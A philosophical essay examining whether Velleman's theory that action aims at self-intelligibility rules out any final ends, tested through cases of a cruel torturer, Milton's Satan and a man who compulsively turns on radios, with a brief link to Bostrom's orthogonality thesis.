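# Can any final goal make sense to the agent who pursues it? Intelligibility as the aim of action, and its limits

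## What it means for action to aim at making sense

Constitutivism is the view that some norms bind all agents because those norms follow from what it is to act. J. David Velleman has developed one of its best-known versions over several books, beginning with *Practical Reflection* in 1989. He holds that whatever else people are trying to do when they act, they are also trying to do what makes sense to them, given their motives and how they see themselves. This raises the question of whether that aim rules out some final ends, the things people pursue for their own sake.

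Philosophers have long disagreed over whether reason can criticise what a person ultimately wants, or only how he pursues it. David Hume took the second view, calling reason the slave of the passions. If Velleman is right that action aims at making sense to the agent, we may be able to criticise some ends without appealing to any value outside the agent, because they would frustrate an aim he already has. But a villain who knows himself well, or somebody who spends his life on one pointless pursuit, may make perfect sense to himself. To decide between these possibilities, we need to know what kind of aim this is and what satisfies it.

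### Aims that come with an activity

Philosophers usually introduce constitutive aims with the example of chess. Two people who move the pieces according to the rules, but neither of whom is trying for checkmate or even a draw, are not playing chess. In *Constitutivism about Practical Reasons*, Katsafanas (2018) says that an activity has a goal as its constitutive aim when (i) every instance of the activity aims at that goal, and (ii) aiming at it is part of what makes something an instance of the activity. The second condition matters because the first could hold by accident. Even if every chess player who ever lived had played partly for enjoyment, enjoyment wouldn't be a constitutive aim of chess, because someone who didn't play for enjoyment would still be playing chess.

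Players have other aims, which can conflict with the aim of checkmate. A player may pass up a mate in two moves to prolong the game, or may even want to lose. Velleman (1996), in *The Possibility of Practical Reason*, imagines playing against a sensitive eight-year-old, and points out that to lose a game one must stay in it, which means continuing to pursue its object, however half-heartedly. A player who starts moving his pieces at random has quit, and his opponent can fairly complain.

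So far this is only a claim about what players are trying to do. Katsafanas connects it to what they have reason to do with a principle he calls Success: an activity's aim is a measure of how well the activity has gone, and that measure gives the people engaged in it reasons to act in some ways and not others. A player has a reason to move his rook if the move brings him closer to checkmate, and a reason not to move it if the move would spoil his chances.

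Reasons that depend on an activity's constitutive aim apply to everyone engaged in that activity. Velleman's example is the sacrifice of a pawn in chess. The reasons for making the sacrifice depend on the player's aim, so they are unlike commands from outside. Yet they apply to every player in that position, bold or timid, because having that aim is what makes someone a chess player. If action itself had a constitutive aim, some reasons would apply to every agent in the same way, whatever the agent wanted.

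People can decline to play chess, but Velleman (2004), in *Replies to Discussion on The Possibility of Practical Reason*, argues that nobody can stand outside action and wonder whether to join in, because anyone who wonders what to do is already deciding, and so already has the aim. David Enoch objects that this doesn't explain why anyone should care about being an agent rather than a "shmagent", a creature much like an agent but without the constitutive aim. Paakkunainen (2018), in *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*, thinks that the published replies have not adequately explained what is wrong with Enoch's challenge. This dispute is about what authority a constitutive aim has. Even if the aim has all the authority constitutivists want for it, the question about final ends remains, since an authoritative standard may still be one that almost anything can meet.

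### The sob and the good cry

Velleman's *How We Get Along* (2009), which brings his theory together, begins with a person who is crying uncontrollably, then gets a hold of himself and settles down to have a good cry. The tears may be the same, but crying is now something he does rather than something that happens to him. In *Responses to Critics* (2014), Velleman returns to the case and asks what has changed.

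His answer is that the sob shows only the person's grief, while the good cry also shows that the person is aware of his grief and sees crying as what it makes sense to do. If he couldn't think what he was crying about, he would ask himself why he was crying, and the tears would taper off. Because he does know, he carries on, and his understanding of himself helps to keep the crying going. Grief is the first-order motive, which gives him something to do. The drive to understand himself is a second-order aim concerning how he acts on his other motives, and it can only "oppose or reinforce" the grief.

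In Velleman's theory, an action makes sense to its agent when he can explain it psychologically, by his motives, traits and circumstances. Velleman borrows the phrase "making sense" from our attempts to explain the world. People also say that an action makes sense when they think there is good reason for it, but Velleman is careful to say that he doesn't mean this. If he did, his theory would claim only that agents have reason to do what they have reason to do. He gives the example of a man who finds himself shopping for shoes that he knows he doesn't need. If the man asked himself "What am I doing?", "buying shoes I don't need" would be a poor answer, because it doesn't help explain why he would do such a thing. Knowing that he doesn't need the shoes makes the purchase harder to explain, and on this theory that is what it means for this knowledge to be a reason against buying them.

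The view is appealing partly because many of the reasons we give do look like this. Someone whistles because he is happy, turns down wine because he doesn't drink, or arrives early because he is punctual. Velleman argues that we can't turn all such remarks into claims about means to an end without badly distorting some of them. He thinks they all let us see the behaviour as flowing from the person.

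### Why think that action has this aim?

The argument, as Katsafanas sets it out, starts from Elizabeth Anscombe's point that a person who does something intentionally knows without observation that he is doing it. Someone walking to his office doesn't have to watch his feet or examine his motives to find out where he is going.

This odd sort of knowledge can be explained by supposing that agents want to know what they are doing. They could satisfy that wish by acting first and then looking, or by forming an expectation about what they will do and then doing it. A person who wants coffee expects to go to the kitchen and pour himself a cup, and his wish to know what he is doing gives him an additional motive to pour it. If he poured the coffee down the sink instead, he would be unable to say what he was doing. Because his expectation is self-fulfilling, he doesn't need to look to see whether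 it is true.

If this is how intentional action comes about, then every action is caused partly by a desire to know what one is doing, and being caused in this way is part of what makes behaviour an action. Those are the two conditions for a constitutive aim. Given Success, it follows that every agent has a reason to do what he will be able to understand himself as doing.

Velleman's 1996 essay illustrates the mechanism with a falling glass. A child brushes a glass off the table, and your hand shoots out and catches it before you have fully noticed that it is falling. The movement has a goal, but it isn't fully your action. Then an older child picks up the glass, smirks and calls to you to catch it. Your hand makes the same movement towards the same goal, but this time you accept that you will catch the glass before you do, and you catch it partly because you have accepted this. Your inclination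 to know what you are doing holds you back until you know what movement you will make, and then reinforces your wish to save the glass. The essay calls the aim "autonomy", meaning conscious control of one's own behaviour. Velleman later disowned the essay's closing pages, but in his 2004 replies an agent still makes sure of knowing what he is doing by not doing anything until he knows that he is going to do it.

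Velleman's argument is an inference to the best explanation, and he says outright that it is not a deductive proof. He also restricts it to what he calls full-blooded action, the paradigm cases in which people fully exercise their agency. The second step is most open to attack. A philosopher who can explain knowledge without observation in some other way, say by what it is to have an intention, doesn't need a standing desire for self-understanding. Ordinary cases also make the desire look superfluous. Hazlett (2009), reviewing *How We Get Along*, describes unwrapping a bagel when hungry and biting into it. He agrees that the bite makes sense, but says he was trying to eat the bagel, not to do something that made sense.

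Velleman thinks most of the process is unconscious, and that deliberate reasoning is only the small part we notice. He points to fifty years of experiments in social psychology in which people came to believe what researchers had induced them to assert, and showed emotions that researchers had led them to think they had. This is decent evidence that people will adjust themselves to fit their self-conceptions, meaning their beliefs about their own motives, traits, values and habits. It is weaker evidence that the same motive is behind every action, including eating a bagel, and no experiment could show that behaviour without this motive isn't action. That last claim rests on how much the theory explains. One can reasonably be unsure about it and still want to know what would follow if it were true.

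### Where the ends come from

A chess player who knew only that he was to checkmate his opponent would have plenty to do, but the aim of making sense gives an agent nothing to do. Velleman explains this in his reply to Phil Clark, a critic in the same symposium, by comparing action to belief. Believers aim at truth, but a sensible person doesn't try to collect as many truths as he can. He aims to believe things only if they are true, and he needs some further reason to have an opinion on a topic in the first place. Likewise, an agent aims to do things only if they make sense, but he also needs some motive for doing them.

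All the agent's ends, then, come from other sources, such as hunger, grief, ambition, affection or spite. In the 1996 essay, Velleman compares action to work under management. Managers direct other people's work without doing a share of it themselves. The constitutive aim, he writes, is neither one of the agent's ends nor something on which those ends converge. When motives compete, the agent chooses whichever option makes more sense to him. Suppose the man who doesn't drink is suddenly curious about the wine. He could explain taking a glass by his curiosity, or refusing it by a habit of many years. If the habit is much the larger part of how he understands himself, refusing makes more sense, and on Velleman's theory that counts in favour of refusing.

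An agent's motives can also interfere with one another, so the test can count against some actions and ends. Velleman observes that disgust dampens laughter, so laughing at a joke makes less sense if the joke is disgusting. A person who adopted an end that conflicted with most of his other responses would have similar trouble explaining himself.

The agent never has to show that his end is worth pursuing. In the crying case, grief makes the crying intelligible because the person recognises the grief and can see how it leads to tears, whether or not the loss deserved them. A stronger demand, evaluative intelligibility, would require an agent to be able to say what is good or desirable about the thing he pursues. Velleman rejects it as a condition on action because he thinks people can act for ends they conceive as bad. Nor can a critic easily bring the demand back by appealing to what is really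 valuable, because Velleman explains value in terms of intelligibility too. On his view, the valuable is whatever it makes sense to value, and the facts about what makes sense are more basic.

Tamar Schapiro, in a passage that Velleman quotes with approval, says that we bring ourselves into accord with our conceptions of ourselves while also bringing those conceptions into accord with ourselves. A person whose ends don't match his picture of himself can therefore change the picture. He can't believe whatever he likes, because a false self-conception will sooner or later lead him to expect actions that he doesn't take. But if he really has the motive behind those ends, a true account of him will include it.

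### The objection

These features of the theory support an objection. (1) An agent's pursuit of an end meets the standard of intelligibility if he can explain it, by his motives, traits and circumstances, at least as well as he could explain any alternative open to him. (2) The constitutive aim supplies no ends of its own and sets no further test for them. (3) For almost any final end, there could be an agent who has a strong, settled motive to pursue it and a true self-conception in which that motive is central. (4) Such an agent could explain pursuing the end at least as well as he could explain doing anything else. (5) Therefore, some agent could pursue almost any final end and fully meet the standard of intelligibility, so the aim rules out almost no final ends.

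The conclusion is only about possible agents, so it doesn't follow that anyone can take up any end. A gentle person who decided to be cruel would find his own behavior baffling, and on Velleman's theory he would have a reason to stop. So the aim can restrict a particular person considerably while being permissive about ends in general. But the source of that restriction also helps the objector. Hazlett notes that practical reason, as Velleman conceives it, never requires people to change in ways that would make no sense given their present self-conceptions. A cruel person would therefore presumably have as much reason to stay cruel as the gentle person has to stay gentle.

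One could resist by rejecting (1) and insisting on evaluative intelligibility after all. Katsafanas illustrates the danger of this with a comparison to driving. If we define driving as operating a vehicle while obeying the traffic laws, then every driver has reason to keep to the speed limit. But we have learned nothing, because we put the law into the definition, and people can drive without aiming to obey it. A constitutivist who defines action as the pursuit of what the agent sees as good needs independent grounds for that definition, or his result will be just as uninformative.

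The other way to challenge the argument is to question (3) together with (4). Saying that an agent's motives and self-conception could all support some terrible or pointless end is easier than describing such an agent in detail, with the rest of a psychology and other people around him. The details might show that he understands himself less well than he appears to. Velleman gives some weight to such considerations, but he doesn't claim that they rule out such an agent. In a phrase that Katsafanas quotes, the norms Velleman derives "favor morality without requiring or guaranteeing it".

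The objection also bears on the orthogonality thesis, which comes from outside the theory of action. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, holds that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with nearly any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means and ends.

A constitutive aim, one that every agent has just by acting, might threaten the thesis if pursuing certain goals would defeat that aim. An agent clever enough to plan well would presumably notice the conflict, and the aim would then incline him to give those goals up. Some combinations of high intelligence and a final goal would therefore be unstable, or would not occur among agents at all. The argument works only if intelligent systems are agents in Velleman's sense, and nothing in Bostrom's definition of intelligence requires them to be.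 The aim would also have to exclude some goals, and if the objection is sound, it excludes hardly any. In that case, a system could satisfy Velleman's account of agency in full, understand itself perfectly, and have almost any final goal.

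## The torturer: does cruelty give its own reasons?

If almost any end could make sense to somebody, we should be able to describe such a person. Cruelty is a good end to begin with because Jonathan Dancy has already raised it against Velleman, who replied in 2004. Dancy asked about a torturer who hears his victim scream. On Velleman's theory, a reason for doing something is a consideration in light of which the agent would know what he was doing if he did it. The torturer who hears the screams knows that he is causing intolerable pain, so the screams seem to be reasons for him to go on.

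A theory with this result would have problems with many actions besides torture. Everything we do has effects, and noticing them is one way we learn what we are doing. A man drilling into a wall late at night may realise that he is waking the baby next door. If realising this gave him a reason to go on drilling, every side effect of an action would count in its favour as soon as the agent noticed it.

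### Effects and explanations

Velleman replies that merely learning an action's effects doesn't give anyone a reason to perform it, and that he never claimed otherwise. An agent wants a description of his action that also explains, at least implicitly, why he is performing it, so it has to connect the action with his motives and circumstances. "Causing intolerable pain" is true of the torturer, but it doesn't by itself explain why he would do it.

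Velleman's man in the shoe shop, who knows that he doesn't need the shoes, has the same difficulty. Presumably he usually buys shoes because he needs them, so he can't explain this purchase in the usual way, and he has no other explanation. That alone counts against the purchase, whether or not there is anything bad about buying the shoes.

The man's not needing the shoes could also count in favour of buying them. If he loves extravagance and knows it, "I don't need them" may explain the purchase, since buying necessities isn't extravagant. Whether the lack of need counts for or against the shoes depends on what else moves him. Similarly, we should expect that whether the screams count for or against the torture depends on what else moves the torturer.

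Velleman makes this dependence on other motives explicit. He distinguishes reasons *for* doing something, which justify it, from reasons *why* it happens, which only explain it. Parkinson's disease can be the reason why someone trembles without being a reason for him to tremble. A justifying reason must be able to influence the agent, and Velleman thinks it does so by making the action intelligible to him. To do that, it must refer to something besides its own influence that already moves him, often a motive, such as grief in the good cry.

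In Dancy's example, at least as Velleman reports it, we know what the torturer is causing but not what motivates him.

### A torturer who enjoys it

Suppose the torturer takes pleasure in other people's pain and has done so for as long as he can remember. He isn't after information and doesn't believe he is serving his country. He sees himself accurately, and he could stop if he chose to. We needn't suppose that he hurts people because he thinks it wrong. He would then be acting for what Orsi, in *Perverse Reasons*, calls a normatively perverse reason, which raises problems of its own.

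The screams play a different role for people who lack his taste. For a conscript who tortures under orders and hates it, they make it harder to understand how he can continue. Like the fact that the shoes are unnecessary, they count against going on. An interrogator who wants a name may hear the screams as a sign that he is about to get it. They help explain why he persists, but only because he wants the name.

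The cruel man doesn't need any further purpose. He already had the motive Velleman requires, because his enjoyment of other people's pain was moving him before he reflected on it. He also knows that he likes making people scream, so "making this man scream" now partly explains to him what he is doing. Stopping would be harder for him to explain, unless he were tired, afraid of getting caught, or felt unusual pity. The screams therefore give him a reason to go on, by Velleman's definition.

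Our ordinary reasons are often circumstances. Clark (2014), in *Inescapability and the Analysis of Agency*, mentions closing a door because there is a cold draught. We readily call the draught a reason, though it is one only for someone who wants to stay warm. So it is hard to see how we could dismiss the victim's screams as mere circumstances and count only the cruelty as the torturer's reason.

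On the reading Velleman rejects, the screams would give every torturer a reason to continue, including the reluctant conscript. He is right that his view doesn't imply this, because effects as such don't count. But he doesn't restrict the content of the motives that do count, so an explanation in terms of "motives and circumstances" can cite cruelty as easily as a wish to keep warm.

The man's cruelty is more than a reason why he tortures, so it isn't comparable to Parkinson's, which is only a reason why someone trembles. This doesn't make his cruelty excusable.

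The torturer's understanding of his cruelty helps to keep him torturing, and for Velleman that is how a justifying reason works. Knowing about one's disease, by contrast, doesn't make one tremble. The comparison with disease would fit better if the torturer couldn't stop. Velleman also thinks that people can act out of a motive without acting for any reason, as the torturer might if he lashed out with no idea why. An unpleasant consequence is that a sadist who understands himself acts for a reason, while one who doesn't may merely be acting out an impulse.

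Nadeem Hussain, another critic in the 2004 exchange, raised a more general worry. An agent can see that a consideration would explain an action and still wonder whether he ought to perform it. The torturer might agree that his cruelty would explain turning the handle again, and still ask whether to turn it. Velleman answers that this isn't an open question for the torturer, because anyone who is deciding what to do already aims at making sense.

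Velleman concedes that an agent who can't step outside this drive needn't approve of it, and he asks what gives it "rational authority" as opposed to mere force. Drawing on Nishiten Shah's work on belief, he suggests we adopt making sense as a norm because it ratifies, and makes more regular, something our minds already do. But the torturer could adopt that norm as comfortably as anyone else. If he asks whether he ought to stop, the answer, on this theory, depends on whether stopping would make more sense given his motives, and for the man we have described it wouldn't. Many readers will therefore doubt that making sense is what reasons are about.

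### "Because I'm cruel"

Velleman's everyday justifications, such as "Because I'm happy" and "I'm punctual", are a good answer to the objection that a real reason must show how an action serves a goal, and that a character trait can't do this. His list also includes a man who shakes his head because he thinks you are wrong, and another who has a woman's picture on his wall because he admires her. The first man may be trying to tell you something, but people also shake their heads at the newspaper. The picture might remind its owner to live up to the woman's example, or he may simply admire her and want it there. We could suggest a goal for each of these people, but we would often be making it up.

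"Because I'm cruel" looks like another remark of this kind. Fileva's account of trait explanations in *Two Senses of “Why”* helps to show why. If we learn that a man gave his supervisor a birthday card because he is kind, we know roughly what sort of reason moved him, and that an obsequious man would have had a different sort. Traits can also explain why someone acted on one reason when he could rationally have acted on another. Abe finds a wallet with $200 in it and returns it because he is honest, although he could have kept the money. In the same way, "because I'm cruel" indicates that the victim's pain attracted the torturer, and explains why he acted on that attraction when he could have shown mercy.

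Fileva also observes that agents seldom cite their own traits. A loyal person thinks that she can't betray her friend, while other people need to mention her loyalty to understand her. The torturer would probably talk about the screams rather than his own cruelty. This needn't be a problem for Velleman, who thinks that agents also interpret themselves, mostly unconsciously.

Still, "I'm punctual" sounds like a justification, while "I'm cruel" sounds like a confession. If Velleman's examples persuade us only because we approve of punctuality and friendship, he has relied on the sort of evaluation he wanted to explain. But some of the examples don't depend on approval. You can accept "I don't drink" as a reason for refusing wine without thinking any better of people who don't drink.

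But nobody was complaining about the refusal. The torturer's victim does have a complaint, and "because I'm cruel" strengthens it even though it explains the action. So the list is good evidence that reasons needn't serve goals, but weaker evidence that explaining an action by one's character is enough to justify it. Velleman could reply that the victim wants a justification addressed to him, whereas the theory is about what gives the torturer reasons. That may be so, but Velleman would then be accepting that the torturer has reasons to torture.

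### Is there one standard for everyone?

Constitutivists hoped to do better than this. Katsafanas describes a man called Allen who has several motives for murdering his uncle, including revenge and an inheritance, and none against it. Most of us want to say that Allen has a reason not to kill him. But Bernard Williams argued that a reason must engage a motive that the agent has or could reach by sound deliberation, which makes it hard to say what Allen's reason could be. Velleman accepts Williams's condition and hopes to meet it with a motive that every agent has, self-understanding, so that some reasons could apply to everyone.

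Clark grants Velleman's account of reasons but argues that it doesn't supply a shared motive. He compares acting with searching. Anyone who searches for his keys must want to find them, and anyone who searches for your dog must want to find your dog. It doesn't follow that all searchers want to find the same thing, or that they have a general desire to find things. Someone could have that desire, and might look for the world's largest frying pan just to find something, but most searches don't begin this way.

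Clark then imagines himself making shrimp Alfredo and sighing as he cooks. The cooking is an action, because he is guided by an idea of what he is doing, while the sighing is mere behaviour. His aim in making the dish is to "exhibit shrimp Alfredo related behavior that I can understand", not to sigh in a way that makes sense. Someone who has never heard of shrimp Alfredo has no such aim and can still be an agent. If every action needs only an aim of its own, there may be no single motive that all agents share.

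In his 2014 reply, Velleman says that Clark himself built this restriction into the analysis. Velleman takes the aim to be general: for any action, to do it only if one understands doing it. His main argument is that agents have to choose between actions. Before the cook decides on shrimp Alfredo, he has no aim about that dish in particular, and he may be considering an omelette. He needs to know which dish it makes more sense to cook, and an aim concerning only one of them couldn't guide that choice.

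Velleman also thinks the comparison with searching fails. Someone wondering whether to look for his keys may not yet have any aim of finding them. But someone wondering whether to do something already aims to do it only if it will make sense, and he can satisfy that aim by not doing it.

This seems a good reply to the suggestion that each action has a separate aim. Clark could reply that each *decision* has one instead, such as the aim of doing something intelligible about dinner. That aim would cover the shrimp and the omelette but not the rest of the cook's life. But if every decision has an aim of the same form, a single general aim is the simpler explanation, and explanatory power is all that Velleman has claimed for his theory.

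If Clark is right, the torturer needs to aim only at understanding his torturing, and a nurse only at understanding her nursing. Each would have a standard to meet, but being agents would give them no further aim in common. Clark suggests that Velleman might fall back on the claim that human beings by nature can't help seeking to understand themselves. A standard based on that motive could apply to every human torturer, though not to an agent with a different nature.

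If Velleman is right, the torturer and the nurse both have to ask which of their options makes more sense. But each asks about their own case, so they can get opposite answers. As Clark also notices, all agents might necessarily want to understand themselves, but what enables each of them to do so might always depend on desires they merely happen to have. In that case, no reason would apply to everyone. A reason that did would have to rest on the shared motive alone.

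In another essay, which he summarises in his 2004 replies, Velleman argues that the axioms of decision theory, the formal theory of rational choice, are norms. His reason is that an agent whose preferences satisfy them can always describe those preferences in a unified way, and so know himself better. One familiar axiom rules out preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Anyone with such preferences, cruel or kind, would have trouble saying what he was after, and so would have a reason to revise them. But the axiom concerns only how preferences fit together, so a torturer who prefers screams to whimpers, and whimpers to silence, satisfies it as long as he also prefers screams to silence.

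## Satan: can someone pursue evil as evil and still make sense?

In our version of Dancy's example, the torturer hurt people because he enjoyed it, and he did not care that torture is wrong. Someone who pursued evil *because* it is evil would be a harder case. Philosophers usually discuss it through Satan in John Milton's *Paradise Lost*, who resolves, after losing his war against God, "Evil be thou my Good." If someone could live by that resolution and still make sense to himself, then consistent villainy would pass Velleman's test.

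Many philosophers would deny that anyone could pursue evil in this way, because they accept the guise of the good, the thesis that whatever we do intentionally, we do because we see something good in it. Kirwin, in *The Guise of the Good and the Agential Perspective on Action*, traces the thesis from Plato through Aristotle, Aquinas and Kant to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson. Its defenders reason that someone who acts on purpose must see some point in what she is doing, since otherwise it would be hard to say why she did it. Plato's Socrates held the stronger view that nobody errs willingly. Most later defenders claim only that the agent must see *some* good in her action, such as a moment's pleasure in something she knows to be foolish.

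The good in question needn't be moral. Boswell (2018), in *Intelligibility and the Guise of the Good*, suggests that "Guise of Justificatory Force" would be a more accurate name for the thesis. He also explains why it matters for a theory like Velleman's. Defenders of the thesis often hold that an action is intelligible to an agent just when, and because, he sees it as good. If they are right, Velleman can't require intelligibility without also requiring evaluative intelligibility, and Satan has no reason to pursue evil unless he finds something good in it.

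### Anscombe's Satan

Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, argues that if someone wants something, we can always ask what he wants it for, or what is desirable about it. The questions end when he gives what she calls a desirability-characterisation. For example, if he wants a boat so that he can sail, and wants to sail because it is fun, asking what the fun is for would miss the point.

Anscombe's own example is a much nastier one, a Nazi who says that it befits a Nazi to spend his last hour exterminating Jews. He tells us what he finds desirable about it when he says "befits", so we can't sensibly ask what he is doing it for. Anscombe adds that we may still attack reasoning like this, even if it contains no fallacy.

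She also says that although a person must see some good in what he wants, no particular good is compulsory. Good takes many forms ("Bonum est multiplex"), but the good he sees "must really be one of the many forms of good", as she writes in a sentence from her book quoted in *On Desiring the Desirable* (1981). He may still be wrong in thinking that the thing he wants has that good. Someone who takes a useless medicine for his health, for example, is wrong about the medicine but right that health is good.

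Anscombe thinks that "Evil be thou my good" can make sense, though people often think it can't. Suppose we ask Satan what the good of evil is, and he says that it's bad. We can understand this answer, but we can also ask what is good about its being bad. He might then condemn good as "impotent, slavish, and inglorious", and say that by making evil his good he keeps his liberty intact, because his will submits to nobody. This answers the question, because liberty is a form of good.

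Anscombe says only that Satan might answer like this, but the answer suits the poem. In the next words, Milton's Satan says that evil at least gives him a divided empire with the King of Heaven. Real people talk this way too. Taliaferro and Knuths begin their defence of the guise of the good with Steve Bannon, a political adviser to Donald Trump, who once said that darkness is good because it is power, and gave Dick Cheney, Darth Vader and Satan as examples.

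### Velleman's Satan

In *The Guise of the Good*, Velleman (1992) calls Anscombe's Satan "a rather sappy Satan". Her Satan rejects the good only because he has found something wrong with it, and he shuns it only for the sake of liberty and glory, which are themselves goods. In Velleman's view, a Satan who thought evil was really good would be just another well-intentioned fool, whereas the real Satan knows that evil isn't worthy of approval and desires it anyway.

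Velleman's jokes rest on an argument about desire. Defenders of the guise of the good often say that desire aims at the good as belief aims at the truth, but Velleman accepts only the part about belief. We treat something as true when we believe it, assume it for the sake of argument or fantasise about it, but we are trying to be right only when we believe it. That is why nobody can believe "I am five inches taller than I really am", although anyone can assume it.

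Velleman thinks that people who are silly, self-destructive or in despair can want a thing while thinking of it as not worth wanting. They couldn't do this if desire aimed at the good in the same way. He suggests that desire instead aims at what is attainable, which distinguishes it from wishing and hoping. You can wish that you had been born in another century, but you can't want it in the way you want lunch, because you know it's impossible. Whether a thing is attainable doesn't depend on whether it is good, so Satan can want evil as evil, and his desire needn't be a failed attempt to want something better.

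In a footnote, Velleman limits his claim to the concept of desire. He thinks this concept allows perverse desires, even if human psychology turns out to prevent us from having them. That limited claim is enough for the objection we are testing, because the objection's conclusion is only about possible agents.

As a reading of Milton, though, Velleman's seems the weaker of the two. Kirwin remarks that people who have spent much time around someone who ruthlessly pursues his own liberty and glory probably wouldn't call him sappy. Fremstedal (2019), in *Demonic despair under the guise of the good*, describes a third possibility besides a Satan who loves evil as such and a well-intentioned fool. On this view, which goes back to Augustine, an evil person puts a lesser good above a greater one. Satan could be right that liberty is good and still be wicked to prefer it to everything else.

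Fremstedal also reports an objection by Sergio Tenenbaum. If badness as such attracted Satan, we would expect him to like foul-tasting food, badly played music and boring activities, which are all bad in their way, but he shows no sign of this. Velleman could reply that tastes are selective, and a music lover doesn't have to love every piece. But a music lover can usually say what he likes about the pieces he does love. If Satan can do the same for moral evil, perhaps by saying that it defies God, then he is Anscombe's Satan after all.

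Another interpretation avoids both of these characters. According to *Is Satan a lover of the good* (2000), Satan and people who hate themselves love success in action rather than secretly loving the good. Such a Satan could see nothing good in evil and want only to succeed at what he has set out to do.

### Smashing the crockery

Even if Velleman is right that desires needn't aim at the good, *reasons* might still have to. Satan's desire for evil might move him to do things, but to act for a reason he might have to see something good in what he was doing. So Velleman needs a second argument, which he bases on a more ordinary person.

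A man in despair after a profound disappointment finds any attempt to improve his life, or the world, absurd. He stays at home with the shades drawn, refuses invitations, curses the day he was born and perhaps smashes some crockery. He isn't trying to feel better. Velleman says that people who smash crockery to feel better didn't feel all that bad to begin with. Smashing things appeals to this man because it is utterly worthless. If it seemed good to him, even just good for someone in despair, he would make a point of not doing it.

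But he isn't acting at random, because breaking the plates makes sense in his mood and giving a dinner party would not. Velleman concludes that a person can still care about what makes sense when he no longer cares about the good. If this is right, Satan can know why he pursues evil, and pursue it for reasons, without being able to answer Anscombe's question about what the good of it is.

Boswell discusses a case that seems to support Kieran Setiya's claim that seeing an action as good isn't enough to make it intelligible. A man called Dave was walking down a quiet street one night when he saw a car approaching, and it occurred to him that he should kneel in front of it. The idea "seemed to make perfect sense", and he knelt. The car stopped just short of him, and when a man got out and demanded to know what he was doing, Dave had no idea, and he still had none 25 years later. Boswell answers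 that the agent has to see some specific form of good in the action, and Dave couldn't name one.

Anscombe's Satan would satisfy this requirement, because he can name liberty. But Velleman can explain Dave's bafflement just as well. Dave doesn't recall being depressed or even sad, so he couldn't trace the kneeling to any motive he knew of. Dave's case therefore doesn't help us choose between the two theories. The person smashing crockery is better evidence, because he can say what moves him and denies there is anything good about it.

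Tenenbaum and Fremstedal have tried to describe despair without giving up the guise of the good. Fremstedal points out that it is hard to be disappointed unless you have lost something you valued. Similarly, Tenenbaum thinks that people with acedia, who seem to stop caring about anything, still have values but believe their circumstances make those values impossible to realise. Fremstedal also draws on Søren Kierkegaard's *The Sickness unto Death*, which describes an extreme, "demonic" despair in which someone rejects all help and takes pride in his misery. Such a person wants to be entirely his own creation and thinks of that as good, though he may seem to love evil for its own sake.

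These descriptions seem plausible, and probably fit more people than Velleman's does. But someone can have valued a marriage or a career without seeing any good in breaking plates after it ends. To rule out Velleman's case, a defender would have to show that this person *must* see some good in what he is doing, whatever he says about it. He may see some, since people do misdescribe their own motives, but I don't see an argument in these replies that he has to.

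Kirwin thinks the two sides are closer than they look. Velleman wrote in 1992 that nobody can act for reasons without caring about "what's justified or (as I would prefer to put it) what makes sense". Kirwin takes this to mean that agents must at least see their actions as justified in some way, and is willing to call that a form of the guise of the good. Gregory likewise finds something like a "guise of reasons" in the 1992 paper. That is a fair reading of the paper, but it fits Velleman's later theory less well. In his 2004 replies, he says that a reason can influence an agent who doesn't think of it as a reason, as long as the agent sees how it would help to explain the action. On this view, Satan would only have to see that his motives explained what he was about to do, even if he didn't think they justified it.

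In the same replies, Velleman withdrew part of the 1992 paper. He had written there that a reason must count in favour of an action by its content alone, whatever attitude the agent takes to it. Nadeem Hussain questioned this, and Velleman admitted that he couldn't defend it as part of his own view. The retraction doesn't affect his argument about Satan, which depends on how desire differs from belief. The crockery case is also unaffected, and may even fit the revised view better, since the worthlessness of breaking a plate counts in favour of breaking it only for someone in that sort of mood. Velleman evidently still accepted some of the paper, because elsewhere in his replies he cites it against the idea that decisions aim at the good. The passage about Satan is also in the 2015 edition that Fremstedal quotes.

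### Would a stricter test exclude him?

Velleman separates what makes sense from what seems good, so his view allows for a wholehearted villain. His Satan has a strong, settled motive for doing evil and knows that he has it. Such an agent could exist, according to the objection.

Satan's resolution even helps him make sense of himself. Velleman (2004) observes that when we declare ourselves for some things and against others, we adopt a general description of our conduct and so gain a further incentive to live up to it. "Evil be thou my Good" is such a declaration. Satan can use it to explain his wicked acts, and an act of mercy would puzzle him. The declaration has to suit the motives he already has, and it suits them well, because Milton's Satan is proud, beaten and bitter.

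Someone who disliked this result could go back to Anscombe and require that agents see some real good in what they pursue. This would exclude Velleman's Satan, who can't say anything good about evil. But it would exclude very few other villains, because any good would be enough, and wicked people nearly always value something even if they don't care about kindness or justice. Anscombe's Satan can cite his liberty, and her Nazi can say that his act befits a Nazi. The Nazi's answer would probably satisfy Velleman too, since it explains what he does by the kind of person he takes himself to be. The torturer can presumably say that he enjoys his work.

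We could exclude even fewer cases by broadening the meaning of "good". If it covers whatever suits the agent's mood or character, then the person smashing crockery sees good in smashing it, and the guise of the good holds. But then Velleman's Satan also sees good in evil, because evil suits his character.

Defenders of the guise of the good don't generally claim that it rules out villains. Fremstedal counts it as an advantage that the thesis makes evil partly intelligible. Taliaferro and Knuths hold that it makes vice intelligible but "still wrong, dysfunctional and horrific". Once we know which goods a villain cares about, we can ask whether he has ranked them sensibly, and we could still understand him if he hasn't. Calvin Seminary's summary of *Wickedness*, a 1984 book by the philosopher Mary Midgley, includes a question of this kind for Satan: is his dignity really more important than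 his entire happiness and that of all his followers?

Oderberg (2015), in *All for the Good*, offers a defence that would give us more to say against Satan. He expects arguments over alleged counterexamples to end in stalemate, so he starts from a theory of goodness in general. He proposes that the good of any living thing is the fulfilment of its natural tendencies, which in rational creatures include tendencies towards knowledge, friendship and beauty. Moral goodness is goodness in this same sense. A human villain would then be acting against his own nature, however well his conduct suited his character. Oderberg acknowledges that this is a lot to accept. His claim about human nature also goes well beyond what follows from being an agent, and the villain could fall short of this standard while understanding himself completely.

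## The man who turns on radios: a life given to one pointless pursuit

To see whether an end can make sense to someone who finds nothing good in it, we need a person who is neither rebelling against the good, as Satan is, nor in despair. Warren Quinn described one in his 1993 essay *Putting Rationality in Its Place*. He imagines being in a strange state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees turned off. He doesn't do this to hear music, the news or anything else.

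Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, specify that the radio man's movements depend on what he believes, so they aren't reflexes. He will enter a room if he thinks there are radios in it, but not if he thinks somebody has wired them with explosives. He has no feelings either way about turning them on. We can add that he has been doing this for thirty years and chose his job and his flat to be near plenty of radios.

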